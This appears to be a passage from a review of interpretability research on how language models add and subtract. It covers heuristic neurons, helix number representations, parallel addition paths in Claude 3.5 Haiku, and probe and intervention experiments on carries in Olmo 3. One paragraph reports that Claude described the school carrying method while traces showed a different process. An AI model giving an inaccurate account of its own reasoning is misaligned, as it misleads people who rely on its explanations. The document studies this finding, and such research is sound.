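Many of the neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to results divisible by 8, or to a number with a particular last digit. Several patterns together can identify an answer that no single pattern could. For example, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8 between 150 and 180, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, rather than ruling out the others, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

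Researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of pattern. They had defined the types after looking at the neurons, so the matches alone are weak evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type was a better test. This lowered accuracy on problems that fit the type by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems.

The circuit was much less useful for predicting errors. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, although the researchers had expected them to have too few. The neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower on these problems. That total leaves out their support for wrong answers, and a model errs whenever a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. The researchers had also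 located the circuit using only problems the model got right.

### Numbers as points on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how models store the numbers they add. They tested three models, including Llama3.1-8B and an older open model called GPT-J, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe each number *a* by its position on a line and on four circles:

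*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with *T* = 10 completes a turn every ten numbers, so a number's position on it gives the last digit. The line and circles together form a kind of helix. To test this description, Kantamneni and Tegmark rebuilt GPT-J's activations for the first number from these nine values and patched them into the model. At the most effective layer, the rebuilt activations had 86% as much effect as the real ones.

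Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotating one number's position by the other's, which is the Clock algorithm that Zhong and colleagues described in small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both numbers to the equals sign, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. This is a serious gap, because any method of adding could leave the sum as a helix, the model's usual format for numbers, so finding that helix does not show that the model used rotation. The fit was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which may use other methods as well.

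This account is mainly about how models store numbers, while the bag of heuristics is mainly about the rules that use them, but the two overlap. For example, a neuron that responds to remainders after division by 5 is responding to a position on the circle with *T* = 5.

### What GPT-J's mistakes ruled out

GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Errors of 10 look like carrying mistakes, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the answers that were 10 too low came mainly from sums that needed a carry. They found no significant association. More than 440 answers must have been 10 too low, so the association should have been easy to detect if lost carries had caused most of them.

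The circles suggest another explanation. The table shows how far apart the right answer and a wrong one are on each circle. The last column adds the cosines of the four angles, so identical positions score 4. Weighting the circles equally is a simplification.

| Size of the error | *T* = 2 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 10 | *T* = 100 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | 72° | 36° | 3.6° | 1.12 |
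| 2 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 7.2° | 1.49 |
| 5 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 18° | −0.05 |
| 10 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 36° | 3.81 |

The numbers 85 and 95 fall at the same point on three of the four circles. GPT-J's final scores tended to rise and fall with a period of ten, so answers 10 away from the right one scored highly. Smaller numbers also tended to score higher, which would explain why GPT-J's answers were more often too low than too high.

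### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The method, introduced in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, approximates the model's neurons with millions of "features" that are easier to interpret, then traces how these features affect one another. The traces are hypotheses about the real model, and the researchers test them by changing features in it.

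They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

This method doesn't need to represent a carry. If the rough estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, and the answer would have been 10 too low. A rough estimate can be that far off whether or not the units digits produce a carry, so the method could produce errors like GPT-J's. Lindsey and colleagues did not study GPT-J, however, so this is only a resemblance.

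When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1, but the traces showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add by a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the algorithm it uses.

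The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that contained no sums. In one citation, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The journal's volume numbers count the years since 1959, so the answer was 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", Claude's prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

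### Neither the school method nor a table of answers

Claude computed the last digit and the rough size of the answer at the same time, while the neurons in Llama3-8B increased the scores of different answers. Neither model worked column by column, as the school method does.

A table of memorised answers would need an entry for each problem. There are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300, so if each of the about 3,200 neurons in Llama's addition circuit stored one answer, they would cover less than 4% of the problems, yet Llama gets 97% right. A table of sums also does not easily explain the citation. The method still uses small memorised facts, much as people do when they know that 6 + 9 is 15.

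These findings may not apply to models that receive one digit per token, such as Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, because those models have to assemble numbers from their digits. Both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark warn of this. The findings therefore don't settle whether those models look one column ahead or make a noisy estimate of the carry. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to publish.

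### Intermediate results that nobody wrote down

Adding two numbers produces few intermediate results. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, looked for intermediate results in longer chains of additions and subtractions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved more than half of the five-step problems without writing any steps. Yu trained a separate probe for every layer and every step to see where each result became readable, and concluded that the model hardly computed the intermediate steps.

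That would fit the shortcuts Lin and colleagues inferred from errors. But it doesn't show that the model used an unsound method, because counting signs also gives the right answer without intermediate results. The model might also have stored intermediate results in a form the probes couldn't detect.

*States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) reports that representations of intermediate states emerge in language models. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used probes to test when results become readable. In two-step problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, where the response gave only the value of A, probe accuracy was 40.8% before the response and 80.7% during it.

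Lindsey and colleagues went further by changing an intermediate result. Claude correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when they replaced the features for Texas with those for California. This is strong evidence that the unwritten step of identifying the state affected the answer. They also found a shortcut that led from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas, so the model was both working step by step and taking a shortcut on the same question. A study that classified it as doing only one of these would have been wrong.

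### Carries in Olmo 3

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) combined an error profile with probes and interventions on a single task, adding numbers of two, four and six digits. Dalton compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which the model's developers had released from successive stages of training. The early version was trained on example responses, the middle version on preferences between responses, and the final version by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

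Accuracy fell with the number of digits, but not steadily with the length of the carry chain. The versions scored between 97% and 100% when a carry passed through every column. They did worst, at 66% to 74%, on problems whose digits suggested carrying but which had no long chain. Each group had the same mix of lengths, so the number of digits doesn't explain the gap. Familiarity might explain it, because the long chains included 9999 + 1, which Dalton also found in the public training data. If the versions had added column by column with a constant risk of dropping each carry, they would have done worse on the long chains than on the problems without them.

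Probes detected carries only moderately well. At the end of the prompt, they were right 71% of the time about whether a carry entered a column in the early version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, they did little or no better than such guessing. Each probe had at most 192 training problems, so more training data might have improved the results.

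Dalton then tried to change the carry. The sums 1427 + 2135 = 3562 and 1421 + 2131 = 3552 both end in 2, but only the first carries into the tens. If the model stores the carry separately, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change 3562 to 3552. Dalton counted only that exact change as a success.

| Intervention | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
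| Push the activations in the direction the probe associates with the opposite carry | No more effect than random directions | No more effect than random directions |
| Train a method to find the part of the activations that holds the carry, then swap that part | 1 of 64 | 8 of 64 |
| Swap all activations in one layer for the eight tokens before the column | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Even some of the eight successes may have come from disrupting the model rather than changing its carry, because a digit that is wrong by one is a common mistake in addition.

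Changing the written working had clearer effects. Dalton gave each of the three versions working written by another version, and all three were more accurate with the final version's working than with the earlier versions'. But in a related test on 100 shorter problems, the early version did best without any working, scoring 99%, compared with 96% using the final version's working and 89% using its own. The final version's working may have led to higher accuracy than the early version's mainly because it contained fewer mistakes. On ten problems that both versions could solve without working, the early version's working led to a wrong answer. When given that working, the early version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the final version on seven.

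### What a failed intervention means

Olmo may not use carries the way column addition does, which could explain the failures. A model that combined the sum's approximate size with its last digit would have no separate carry to swap. A probe might still detect carries in such a model. The digits determine whether a carry occurs, so activations that represent the digits can reveal it even if the model never uses it.

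The model may instead use the carry, but Dalton changed it in the wrong place or in only one of several places. When a model writes out its working, the carry also appears in the text. Dalton tested this by blocking the final version's access to parts of its working. Blocking the statement that used a carry disrupted the affected digit little more than blocking a random statement. Blocking both that statement and the one before it, which usually produced the carry, reduced accuracy on the whole sum from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair reduced it to 78.6%. The model could apparently recover the carry from either statement. Blocking both also changed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so the loss of the carry may not account for the whole drop.

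A failure is therefore much weaker evidence about the algorithm than a success. Suppose an experimenter has a 20% chance of finding the right place to change a separate carry if the model uses one, and the predicted answer would appear by accident 1% of the time if it doesn't. A success would favour the carry by 20 to 1, while a failure would count against it by only 99 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. Testing more pairs in the same place barely helps. Zero successes in 64 attempts is good evidence that this particular swap works less than 5% of the time, but it isn't evidence about whether a swap would work at a different layer or with a larger group of tokens.

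Failures would be more informative if the method had first worked on a model known to use carries. Researchers could train a small network to add column by column and confirm that the method can change its carries before trying it on Olmo.

### Using errors to choose the intervention

Researchers can collect an error profile from thousands of problems, even for a model whose activations they can't see. Error profiles are therefore useful for generating hypotheses and for checking how widely a method applies. Interventions can test whether part of a model causes its answers, but so far each has covered a narrow set of inputs, such as numbers that fit in one token, a single citation, or 64 matched pairs of sums. Even a successful intervention can be consistent with several algorithms, as it was in the networks trained on XOR.

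Evidence from errors and evidence from inside the model are most useful when one shows where to look for the other. In GPT-J, the errors ruled out lost carries as the main cause, and the model's internal scores then suggested why it missed by 10. Researchers could take the same approach to the dispute over carries in models that write one digit at a time. If these models estimate the carry noisily, changing that estimate slightly should often change the first digit of the answer to 147 + 255, where the estimate is close to the boundary, but rarely the first digit of the answer to 147 + 293. Researchers would first have to find the estimate inside the model. They could then check whether the size of the change needed to alter each answer predicts how often the model gets that sum wrong without intervention.
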